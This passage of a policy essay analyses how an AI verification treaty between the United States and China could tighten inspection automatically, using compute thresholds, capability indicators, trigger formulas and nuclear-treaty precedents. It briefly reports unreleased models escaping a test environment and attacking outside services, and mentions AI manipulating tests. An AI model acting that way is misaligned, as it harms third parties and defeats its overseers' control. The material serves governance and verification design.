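The proposals also start from very different limits. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four would ban training above a set amount of compute: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Reaching the lowest limit in a 100-day run would take about 117 H100s, and reaching the highest would take about 117,000. If efficiency triples each year, a developer under the strictest limit would need about 6.3 years to make up this thousandfold difference and match a model trained today just below the most permissive limit.

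Efficiency also doesn't always improve smoothly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at once. A timetable that divided the threshold by three each year would be badly out of date after such a discovery. A clause could set the yearly reduction in advance and let a technical body make extra cuts, with a new estimate of g each year.

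Even then, the falling threshold only preserves the original coverage. To make reporting stricter, a step has to lower the threshold by more than the gain in efficiency. The threshold also has a practical floor. If the limit on undeclared clusters started at 16 H100s and fell threefold each year, it would be below two H100s after two years, and ordinary computers would eventually come under inspection. The draft treaty tries to avoid this by banning research that would make training more efficient. That would slow the fall in the threshold, but it would require governments to monitor researchers as well as chips.

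### Who decides when the rules change

Most current proposals depend on officials or national leaders to change the rules. The table lists separately what would happen automatically, what somebody would have to decide, and what the proposal settles at the start.

| Proposal | Automatic | Left to a decision | Settled at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | An emergency change to a threshold lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it | Lower thresholds and each stage of the build-up | Initial thresholds and deadlines for chip registers |
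| Scholefield and colleagues | A run above the threshold comes under audit | Whether to pause development | The types of audit |
| Plan A | Little | What AI companies may train, and when to raise the ceiling on capability | Audited data centres and open research |
| Wagman | Development slows when agreed warning signs appear | Whether the signs have appeared | The signs and the steps that slow down |
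| Shih and colleagues | No automatic step proposed in outline | Which methods both countries accept | None; the work surveys methods |

The draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring above 10^22. If inaction would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could change these thresholds immediately. The change would end after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. Under a ratchet clause, a change would instead stay in force unless it was rejected. The treaty's stages also depend on political will. They run from joint declarations, through confidential disclosures and tests of verification methods, to a full agreement.

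*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty with a compute threshold. A model above the threshold would have to undergo audits, which would also cover its developer's security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause the model's development. The audit requirement starts automatically, but it applies only to that model, whereas a ratchet step would apply to every large data centre.

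The threshold in such a treaty would still need revision. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for an annual meeting of states in Geneva and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. At a threefold yearly gain, a threshold set correctly at one annual meeting would be three times too high by the next. With revisions every two months, it would be only 20% too high by the next revision. But if rivals must agree to each revision, meeting more often mostly gives them more chances to disagree.

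Plan A puts the heaviest verification near the beginning. *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* describes a sequence in which countries would declare their computing infrastructure and pause new training runs. After long negotiations, training would resume and companies would publish their algorithms. The United States and China would then raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. The scenario has no fixed formula for deciding what to forbid. In an episode set in 2031, regulators disagree about a Chinese company's work on models that learn on the job, and the American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it.

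*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments will hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to each other without knowing how they would settle such disputes. One of the scenario's writers replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that open research with case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the current situation. That may be true, but each tightening would then depend on how well the two leaders get along that year.

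Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, comes closest to an automatic rule. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the AI research that AI does by itself, attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual growth in chip use. If the signs showed that AI was approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or stop. Somebody would still have to judge whether safeguards were keeping up. The rule also limits development instead of tightening inspection, but a ratchet clause could use the same signs to bring in inspectors.

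The most recent of these works, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), groups verification methods into human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring built into infrastructure. It leaves the choice of practical arrangements to further research, testing and consultation with governments and industry. A clause that tightens requirements depends on that work, because it can only require inspectors to use methods that both countries have accepted.

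### What closer inspection gives away

Inspection can make a country less secure even if it has nothing to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that it threatens the inspected state. Rivals often cannot find a level of monitoring that does both. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off between transparency and security among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

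A register of data centres is also a list of targets. The draft treaty treats this as an advantage, since governments could more easily disable a cheater's chips if they were in known places, but military planners might see it as a vulnerability. Access to training records could also increase the monitoring needed, because a country that learns its rival's methods will catch up faster, which shortens the response window in Gan's model.

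A ratchet clause makes this conflict worse over time, because it opens more records just as they become most valuable to a rival. When a government signs, it knows it will have to open more records later, but it cannot know how valuable they will be.

Even a well-designed system requires states to trust a lot. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the other side's willingness not to use inspections for spying. This is a strong objection to describing Plan A as a deal that needs no trust, but a weaker one to inspection in general, because without inspection, states would have to trust their rival's word.

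Plan A avoids part of the conflict by having companies publish their algorithms, which leaves inspectors less to steal. Publishing the methods would also help covert projects, but sharing them only between governments might not be much safer. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant suggested permanently stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that if a laboratory then discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and each could use it in secret.

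Verification can also threaten the privacy of people who use AI. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would give governments physical access to readable data from nearly all use of AI, including what people type into it. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody stores their data, while up to 100 billion could run without any such guarantee. The scenario's writers replied that the plan would still work reasonably well if a much larger share had the guarantee. Negotiators could set that share in the first tier, before anyone builds a system that reads everything by default.

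### Checking data without handing it over

Engineers are working on ways to let inspectors check what a data centre did without reading everything it processed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that starts with taps on every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world. The taps compute hashes of all the data that passes, and inspectors keep these hashes while the operator keeps the data. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data and reveals practically nothing about its content.

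Later, an inspector can pick a hash and challenge the operator to produce its data. The operator sends the data to a closed facility, which checks that they match the hash and comply with the treaty. Inspectors would need only the result. Checks on hashes alone would miss some messages that an operator might hide in the timing of signals or the labels on data packets, so a separate device would remove such messages.

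The inspectors can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If 1% of the records conceal forbidden work, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, that chance falls to 26%, and inspectors need about 3,000 records to restore it to 95%. A ratchet clause could therefore tighten verification by raising the sample from 300 to 3,000, without sending inspectors into more buildings. More data would pass through the closed facility, so a leak there would do more damage, but the other government would still receive only the results.

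*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a related design that also relies on network taps and random samples. The checking would happen on computers with no connection to the outside. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could be an alternative later, but the paper treats them as a second choice until the technique matures. It says the system could distinguish training from ordinary use and attribute each computation to a particular piece of hardware and a particular time. With that precision, a treaty could allow existing models to keep running while restricting new training.

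It is uncertain how soon any of this will be ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the plan's monitoring technology is one to two years away. The draft treaty relies on an estimate of two to five years for on-chip mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. These estimates describe different things, and a working demonstration would need much more development before both governments trusted the equipment in thousands of buildings. Friedman notes that Plan A's own assessment describes core work on physical inspection, protection against leaks and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

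More money might get the equipment ready sooner. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. But AI could still reach a capability threshold before the equipment is ready, so negotiators could write two versions of each step. Inspectors would use a larger sample if the taps and the closed facility are working when AI crosses the trigger level, and would otherwise get supervised access to the records and the site until the equipment works. Physical inspection is available now, so the step would not have to wait for technology, and a government that wanted to protect its secrets would have a strong reason to finish the equipment.

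## Choosing indicators and setting the trigger levels

A ratchet clause cannot respond until its indicator moves. In 1991, after a crisis in which supervisors had let failing banks stay open for years, the US Congress introduced prompt corrective action, an automatic rule whose indicator moves late. The rule sorts banks into five categories by their capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the deposit insurance fund. A bank whose capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets has to submit a plan to restore it and faces limits on growth. If its tangible equity, a narrower measure of capital, falls to 2% of assets, the regulator generally has to close the bank within 90 days.

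The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the rule in 2011. It found that every bank that went through the procedure because of falling capital and then failed in the financial crisis cost the insurance fund money. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those at failed banks that never went through it. Regulators still valued the rule, partly because it made closures more orderly. The main trouble was the indicator, because a bank's capital falls when the bank records its losses, which may be years after it made the bad loans. Supervisors had often seen problems well before that, but the capital rule did not oblige them to act. The GAO recommended that they consider adding triggers that would require earlier action.

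### Seven candidates

In AI, the closest equivalent to a fall in bank capital is a serious incident. The table compares incidents with six other indicators that a treaty could use.

| Indicator | When it moves | Noise | Can a rival check it? | How fast it saturates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | Before training begins | Low | Yes, for declared chips | Never |
| Training compute | When a developer plans a run | Low | Mostly, from chips and records | Never |
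| Capability index | Once a model exists | Moderate | Yes, for public models | Slowly, as testers can add harder tests |
| Length of tasks AI completes | Once a model exists | High at the top of the scale | Yes, for public models | Quickly |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Once a model exists | High | Poorly, as many tests are secret | Quickly for easy tests |
| Speed-up of AI research | Before the models that the research produces | High | Poorly | Never |
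| Serious incidents | After something has gone wrong | Very high | Only if outsiders notice | Never |

Compute does best on three of the four criteria and is the only model-free indicator, so it keeps changing during a pause, when the declared models stay the same. But it is only loosely connected to danger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If runs grow fourfold a year and training becomes three times as efficient, as the draft treaty assumes, the combined increase is twelvefold, or a doubling every 3.3 months. Under a clause based only on the size of runs, the doubling time would be six months.

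The Epoch Capabilities Index measures what models can do by combining many tests into one score, estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this gives the index broad coverage but makes the score harder to interpret. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index. Its scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year on the trend that dprkay (2026) used to re-plot the data in *dprkay's Shortform*.

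Anthropic's version of the index showed faster capability growth with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, according to the think tank IFP. A treaty tied to Anthropic's version would therefore have tightened inspection, while one tied to Epoch AI's would have left it unchanged.

Task length is easier to picture. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because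 METR had few tasks long enough to separate strong models. At doubling times of 89 to 131 days, that interval covers 11 to 16 months of progress.

METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The same page lists prominent models for which METR had no figure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

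Different analyses agree better on how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing than on the length itself. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses another set of tasks, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's 131 days, but puts Opus 4.6 at 38 hours. Part of the difficulty is that the human times used for comparison are uncertain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measured time for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for such uncertainty changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. Negotiators should therefore define the trigger level on a fixed set of tasks and convert it whenever the testers replace them. When METR changed its tasks, its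 estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

AI also performs differently on tests than at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years at the rate METR has measured since 2023. If governments fear an AI that can do a month of real work, a trigger set at a month of benchmark work could be reached much too early. This is a good reason to define the level of concern in the same units as the test. The test is still useful because it shows the direction and pace of change.

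### Measuring the speed-up of AI research

AI that accelerates AI research gives the earliest warning of capabilities to come, but the acceleration can be measured in several ways. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how much these measures can differ. Overall progress comes from more compute and better algorithms, so if AI improves only the algorithms, they have to advance perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithmic progress itself depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. In a simple model where labour and compute matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress without extra compute takes nine times the effective labour, or around ten times once the problems get harder. A treaty that refers to a "tenfold speed-up" without saying what is being measured could therefore mean either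 the current situation or something far more extreme.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of the process, the ability to choose experiments and learn from them. An AI model directs a fixed coding agent on eight research problems, and its score is how many times less experimental compute it needs than the best human expert to get the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading score has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But if the same runs are graded by their final performance, the doubling time is 14.6 months and the trend has no break. The tasks are secret so that developers can't train on them, but this means a rival state would have to trust whoever keeps them.

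METR has tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result that Anthropic's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. dprkay found that a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data quite well.

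This indicator would be especially hard for a rival to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. It would have even more reason to withhold that information from Chinese inspectors.

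Two governments could run a shared experiment, which might reveal less about a laboratory than opening its records would. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they reached Opus 4.6's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The governments could repeat this experiment together every few months. The results would cover only one task and the models that the laboratory supplied, so they could supplement the other indicators but not replace them.

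Verifiers can learn about incidents without laboratory access when there are outside victims. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked external services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But incidents depend heavily on chance. If a dangerous capability produced a visible incident once every ten months on average, there would be a 30% chance of a whole year without one. A treaty could reasonably let an incident trigger a tightening step, as long as the step can also be triggered without one.

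### The placement rule

Suppose an indicator doubles every d months and will eventually reach L, the level at which the parties want the next tier to be working. If measuring the indicator and setting up that tier take k months, the clause has to trigger k months before the indicator reaches L. It goes through k/d doublings in that time, so the trigger level is

T = L × 2^(−k/d)

With k = 12 and d = 4, the indicator doubles three times during the preparations, so the trigger level has to be one eighth of the level of concern. If d is 3, the trigger level has to be one sixteenth. The table applies the rule to the published growth rates.

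| Growth rate | Doubling time | Trigger level with 6 months' preparation | Trigger level with 12 months' preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR task length, since 2019 | 197 days | 53% of L | 28% of L |
| METR task length, since 2023 | 131 days | 38% of L | 14% of L |
| METR task length, since 2024 | 89 days | 24% of L | 6% of L |
| TasteVal, compute saved | 3.0 months | 25% of L | 6% of L |
| TasteVal, final performance | 14.6 months | 75% of L | 57% of L |

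If an index rises by a steady number of points each year, the parties should set the trigger by subtracting the expected rise from the level of concern instead of dividing. At 29 points a year, a clause that needs 12 months of lead time should trigger 29 points below that level.

If the indicator is the size of training runs but the concern is a capability, the trigger level has to account for algorithmic progress. For example, a capability might need 10^27 FLOP at today's efficiency. If runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, so the trigger for a 12-month preparation period is one twelfth of 10^27, or about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A trigger based only on the growth in runs would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and would give less than seven months' notice.

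The preparation time k has to include all the time between the indicator reaching T and inspectors starting the stricter work. If the parties test every quarter, up to three months can pass before anyone measures the indicator. The measurement usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. These delays are small compared with the time needed to build equipment. A tier that depends on two years of engineering would need a trigger at one sixty-fourth of L if d is 4, which in practice means starting the engineering when the treaty is signed.

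An indicator needs to be reliable only up to the trigger level T, not up to the level of concern L. METR's tasks give usable readings up to 16 hours. If preparation takes 12 months and the doubling time is 131 days, a 16-hour trigger would leave enough time to prepare for a level of concern of about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks, which the tasks can't measure. This helps only if models have not already passed the trigger.

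AI may already have passed some trigger levels. If negotiators set the level of concern on TasteVal at 16 times a human expert's efficiency, the trigger level would be 1, and Opus 5.5 has already scored 2.3. At the current rate of progress, AI would reach 16 about eight months after that result. The next tier of verification would then have to take effect as soon as the treaty does, using whatever methods are ready.

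The rule's weakest part is its assumption that d stays constant. In November 2025, the TasteVal trend would have shown a doubling time of 14 months, so a clause designed to give 12 months' notice would have set the trigger at 55% of L. Once the doubling time fell to three months, the indicator would have gone from the trigger to L in only 2.6 months. Even the current estimate of d has a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, which puts the right trigger level for a 12-month preparation period anywhere between about 1/130 and 1/5 of L.

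A treaty can partly address this by fixing L and k and recalculating T from new data at set dates, using the fastest credible growth rate. But no formula can give a year's notice of a change that happens within the year. Cutting k is more reliable, because shorter preparation protects the parties even if their estimate of d is poor. With three months' preparation, the same interval for TasteVal gives trigger levels between 29% and 66% of L.

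### Firing too early and too late

Measurement error can make a trigger fire before the true capability reaches the trigger level, or keep it from firing afterwards. Suppose the trigger level on an index is 100, the true score rises by two points a month, and each monthly reading has a random error with a standard deviation of four points. Two months before the true score reaches 100, a reading has a 16% chance of being at least 100. Each month adds another chance of a false crossing, so the total chance that the trigger fires early is 47%.

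If the clause requires two consecutive readings of at least 100, the chance of triggering the stricter tier early falls to 6%, but the response is also slower. Two months after the true score reaches 100, there is a 30% chance that the stricter tier has still not been triggered, compared with 1% under the single-reading rule. These figures assume that each month's error is independent. If the test consistently underestimates a certain kind of model, repeating it every month won't correct the error.

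Firing early costs the parties money and secrets for longer than necessary, and in Gan's model an agreement can fail because verification costs more than it is worth. Firing late can leave them without adequate inspection when a rival breaks out. If each month of delay does five times as much harm as a month of premature inspection, the total expected cost is lowest when the chance of firing late is one in six. The parties can achieve this by lowering the trigger level further:

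T = L × 2^(−(k/d + s))

Here s is a safety margin, measured in doublings. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 doublings, and a margin of about that size leaves a one-in-six chance that the trigger comes too late. With k = 12 and d = 4, this margin lowers the trigger from one eighth of L to about one fifteenth. METR's interval extends further upwards than downwards, so a careful negotiator would want a somewhat larger margin.

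A treaty should also avoid making officials argue about tiny differences near the trigger level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. With errors as large as METR's, a gap of 0.03 has no practical meaning. The clause could take effect whenever the upper end of an agreed confidence interval crosses the trigger level. A state that thought this unfair could help pay for a more precise test, because narrowing the interval would postpone the tighter requirements.

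### Any one indicator or a majority

A clause that uses several indicators is less vulnerable to the faults of any one of them. Suppose there are three indicators with independent errors, each with a 10% chance of firing too early and a 20% chance of firing too late.

| Rule | Fires too early | Fires too late | Fires too late if one indicator has saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 10% | 20% | Always |
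| Any one of three | 27% | 1% | 4% |
| Two of three | 3% | 10% | 36% |

The two-of-three rule seems a sensible compromise while all three indicators work, but if one stops working, the other two must both reach their trigger levels, and the chance of tightening late more than triples. Negotiators should expect this to happen during the life of a treaty, because task-length readings are already unreliable at the high end. They could let the any-one rule apply whenever an indicator has saturated, which would give states that dislike early inspection a reason to maintain the tests.

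A majority rule would also work poorly during a pause. If two of the three indicators measured declared models, growth in installed compute could never tighten verification by itself, even while it shortened the response window. Compute should therefore be able to trigger a step on its own.

Real errors are also not independent. The capability indexes draw on overlapping tests, and a developer that understates one model's ability may lower several readings at once. Adding a third index made from the same tests would barely improve either rule. Installed compute, a capability test and a measure of research speed-up make a better set because they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

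The number of indicators required to trigger a step can also depend on how much damage a false alarm would do. A false alarm that raises a random sample from 300 records to 3,000 does limited damage, so any one indicator could be enough. Requiring two is easier to defend when the step opens a laboratory's training records, because disclosure cannot be undone.

### An early list of tripwires

The formula needs a value for L, but statistical methods can't determine how much capability is too much. Karnofsky (2024), then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, offered a starting point in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He looked for abilities that might appear fairly soon, could do enormous damage and would need safeguards that were hard to put in place. The damage criterion was a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance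 of one costing over $10 billion. The paper discloses that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

For each ability, Karnofsky described a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could realistically run. The table lists the six tripwires, with a simplified version of each test and a judgement of where AI stood in late 2026.

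| AI that can | Hardest realistic test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guide a non-expert to a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe laboratory work of similar difficulty | Not shown, though models do well on easier tests |
| Bring a moderately funded state weapons programme up to the level of top experts in 2023 | Scientists with some expertise attempt harmless versions of expert tasks | Not shown, though some component skills exist |
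| Make professional persuasion dramatically cheaper | Randomised trials of the cost of changing a vote | Unclear |
| Bring a moderately funded state's cyber operations up to the top tier | Ordinary specialists with AI attack consenting partners | Possibly reached |
| Dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Researchers with early access to a model try to raise their discovery rate | Probably reached |
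| Do all the work of a top AI research team, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Real research tasks, and the trend in overall performance | Acceleration probably reached, full automation not |

The cyber judgements rest on IFP's description of Claude Mythos as a significant jump in cybersecurity capabilities, and on the July attack. Neither is a limit eval. The attack shows several models carrying out a coordinated operation, but it doesn't show how much they would help a government with mediocre hackers.

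For AI research, Karnofsky set two alternative conditions, full automation or a dramatic acceleration over the pace of 2022 to 2024. Full automation, the stricter condition, has not been reached. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect it by 2028, and a simple METR forecast has over 99% of AI research tasks automated in 2032, according to IFP. On acceleration, METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has about doubled, but it uses a later baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025. The length of tasks AI can complete has grown faster since 2024 than over the longer period, so the increase over Karnofsky's baseline is probably larger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold in July.

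Karnofsky's tripwires are the points at which an AI developer should already have strong safeguards. In a ratchet clause they would be levels of concern, and the trigger levels would have to be lower. One way to find those lower levels, suggested by the paper, is to use a cheaper test of an ability that a model would need before it could pass the limit eval. A model that fails the cheaper test is probably well short of the danger. For the first tripwire, the test could be answering laboratory questions or guiding novices through one difficult step of the work.

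The laboratory questions have already lost most of their value as a warning. IFP reports that current models significantly outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures, and that AI can design working viral genomes. Negotiators who want an indicator for biological weapons would now have to use supervised laboratory trials, which take longer and cost more. The extra time would increase k, which would require an even lower trigger level.

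## Learning from treaties that already tie inspection to quantities

Negotiators have written trigger levels into treaties on nuclear explosions, uranium and industrial chemicals since the 1970s. The treaties' details are useful because the drafters had to deal with late changes of plan, missing data and a country that signed just before the rules tightened.

### Nuclear tests above a planned size

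The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) between the United States and the Soviet Union, known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, bans underground tests above 150 kilotons. Its original articles left each side to check the other with its own instruments, such as satellites and distant seismometers. A protocol that took effect with the treaty in December 1990 added rights that depend on the size of the planned explosion. Above 35 kilotons, the other country may inspect the site to confirm the testing country's declarations about it. Above 50 kilotons, it may also measure the yield by tracking the shock wave with cables in a nearby hole, by recording ground motion at agreed seismic stations, or both. If it uses the cables, it gives up the separate site inspection.

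Both trigger levels are far below the limit. A test declared at 50 kilotons would have to reach three times its declared size to break the treaty. Because the rights depend on the planned yield, inspectors have time to drill and install their equipment before the explosion. Inspectors would lose this preparation time under an AI treaty whose inspection rights depended on a finished model's test score.

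The drafters also provided for a country that kept its tests small. If it planned fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side could still measure two of its largest tests. From the sixth year, if it planned none above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure one of its largest. A country could not avoid measurement by postponing a small test until the next year, because the other side kept the right to measure it. If a country raised a planned yield past 50 kilotons at a late stage, the other side could reconsider whether to send inspectors, and if it sent them, the test had to wait at least 180 days. Explosions within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle two kilometres wide counted as one test, with their yields added together.

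These rights applied to tests from 29 June 1991, 200 days after the treaty entered into force. Soviet scientists spent several weeks that summer monitoring preparations for an American test called Hoya, but they were not there for the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Test Shakes Las Vegas*. The rights were little used after that, because the Soviet Union had already carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States carried out its last in September 1992. The protocol is therefore good evidence that two rivals can agree on such inspection rights and start using them, but weak evidence about whether the rights keep working over many years.

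The two countries also took sixteen years to bring the treaty into force after signing it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the eventual ratification to the success of joint verification experiments, in which each side tried out the measurements at the other's test site. An AI treaty could schedule similar trials before any tier depends on a new method.

### An inspection ceiling that grows with the material

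The IAEA's safeguards use a formula as well as fixed steps. Paragraph 80 of *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for the agency's agreements with states without nuclear weapons, limits how much routine inspection a facility can receive in a year. The limit depends on the amount of nuclear material, measured in effective kilograms. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, each kilogram counts as the square of its enrichment, which is 0.81 effective kilograms at 90% and 0.0016 at 4%.

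If E is the facility's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater, the ceilings for facilities above five effective kilograms are

- plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%: 30 × √E inspector-days a year, but never less than 450
- most other facilities: 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days a year

Reactors and sealed stores have a flat ceiling of 50 inspector-days instead. An inspector-day is up to eight hours of access for one person.

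| Facility | Material | E | Yearly ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium plant | 400 kg | 400 | 600 inspector-days |
| The same plant, four times as large | 1,600 kg | 1,600 | 1,200 inspector-days |
| Fuel factory, uranium at 4% | 300 tonnes | 480 | 292 inspector-days |
| The same factory, four times as large | 1,200 tonnes | 1,920 | 868 inspector-days |

At the plutonium plant, quadrupling the material only doubles the maximum inspection time, so the ceiling falls from 1.5 inspector-days per kilogram to 0.75. The ceiling also jumps at five effective kilograms. A facility with that amount or less gets at most one routine inspection a year, while a plutonium plant with slightly more can get up to 450 inspector-days.

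The formula limits how much inspection states must accept, but doesn't guarantee that they get enough. The same model agreement requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. A ratchet clause needs a minimum level of inspection as well as a maximum, because an inspectorate with a small budget or timid leadership could otherwise leave a new tier largely unused. The maximum still helps in negotiations. A government can calculate from its own building plans how much inspection it might one day have to accept, which makes it easier to sign before the burden arrives.

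A compute treaty could copy the square-root rule. If the number of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, there are 16 times as many after two years, and the ceiling on inspector-days rises fourfold. The monitoring intensity needed for deterrence roughly doubles over the same period. But inspectors could spend only a quarter as much time on each chip, and there is not yet a way to convert inspector-days into monitoring intensity, so the higher ceiling may not be enough.

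### A tier that switches itself on

The closest precedent for a ratchet step is the small quantities protocol, an addition to a safeguards agreement for states with little or no nuclear material. More than 100 states have concluded one, according to the IAEA. The protocol suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures in the main agreement. Because the state has already accepted those procedures, they take effect without a vote or a new treaty when it no longer qualifies for the protocol.

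*Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the limits. A state can have up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, with the uranium weighted by enrichment, as well as ten tonnes of natural uranium, twenty tonnes of the most depleted uranium, and twenty tonnes of thorium. Under the original 1974 text, the suspension also ended if the state put nuclear material into a facility such as a reactor.

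This version suspended the state's duty to make an initial report of its nuclear material, along with all the inspection procedures. The IAEA therefore could not check whether a state was still under the limits that justified the suspension, because it got the necessary information only from states already in the stricter tier. An AI treaty would repeat this serious mistake if it started chip counts only after a country passed a certain number of chips.

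In June 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors agreed that the protocols were a weakness in the safeguards system. There were 76 in force, according to the IAEA (2005). UNIDIR reports that the agency would have preferred to abolish them, but the Board chose to revise the text. From 20 September 2005 the Board would approve only the new version. *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out that version, under which the suspension lasts until the state exceeds the limits or decides to build or authorise a facility. States also have to report their material from the start, and inspectors may check those reports.

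Under the original text, a state had to tell the IAEA about a new facility only six months before putting nuclear material into it. The revised text requires notice as soon as the state decides to build, which may be years before the reactor runs. For AI, the equivalent would be a verification step triggered when a company decides to build a large data centre, rather than when it finishes training a model there.

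But the Board could not impose the revision on states that already had the original protocol, so the IAEA had to write to each of them and ask them to accept it. By May 2025, all eleven Middle Eastern states with protocols except Yemen had the revised text.

### Saudi Arabia's nineteen years

Saudi Arabia signed the old version of the IAEA's small quantities protocol three months before the agency's Board tightened the rules. *Saudi Arabia ready to sign key nuclear safeguards pacts* (Business Recorder, 2005) reported that the country wrote to the IAEA on 9 March 2005, saying it had authority to sign a safeguards agreement and the protocol, while the agency was considering eliminating the protocol. The Board approved both on 16 June, and Saudi Arabia signed them the same day. Western governments had pressed for some form of monitoring, but the Board "had no choice", as Fox News' *IAEA exempts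 Saudis from nuke inspections* put it, because the protocol was still on offer.

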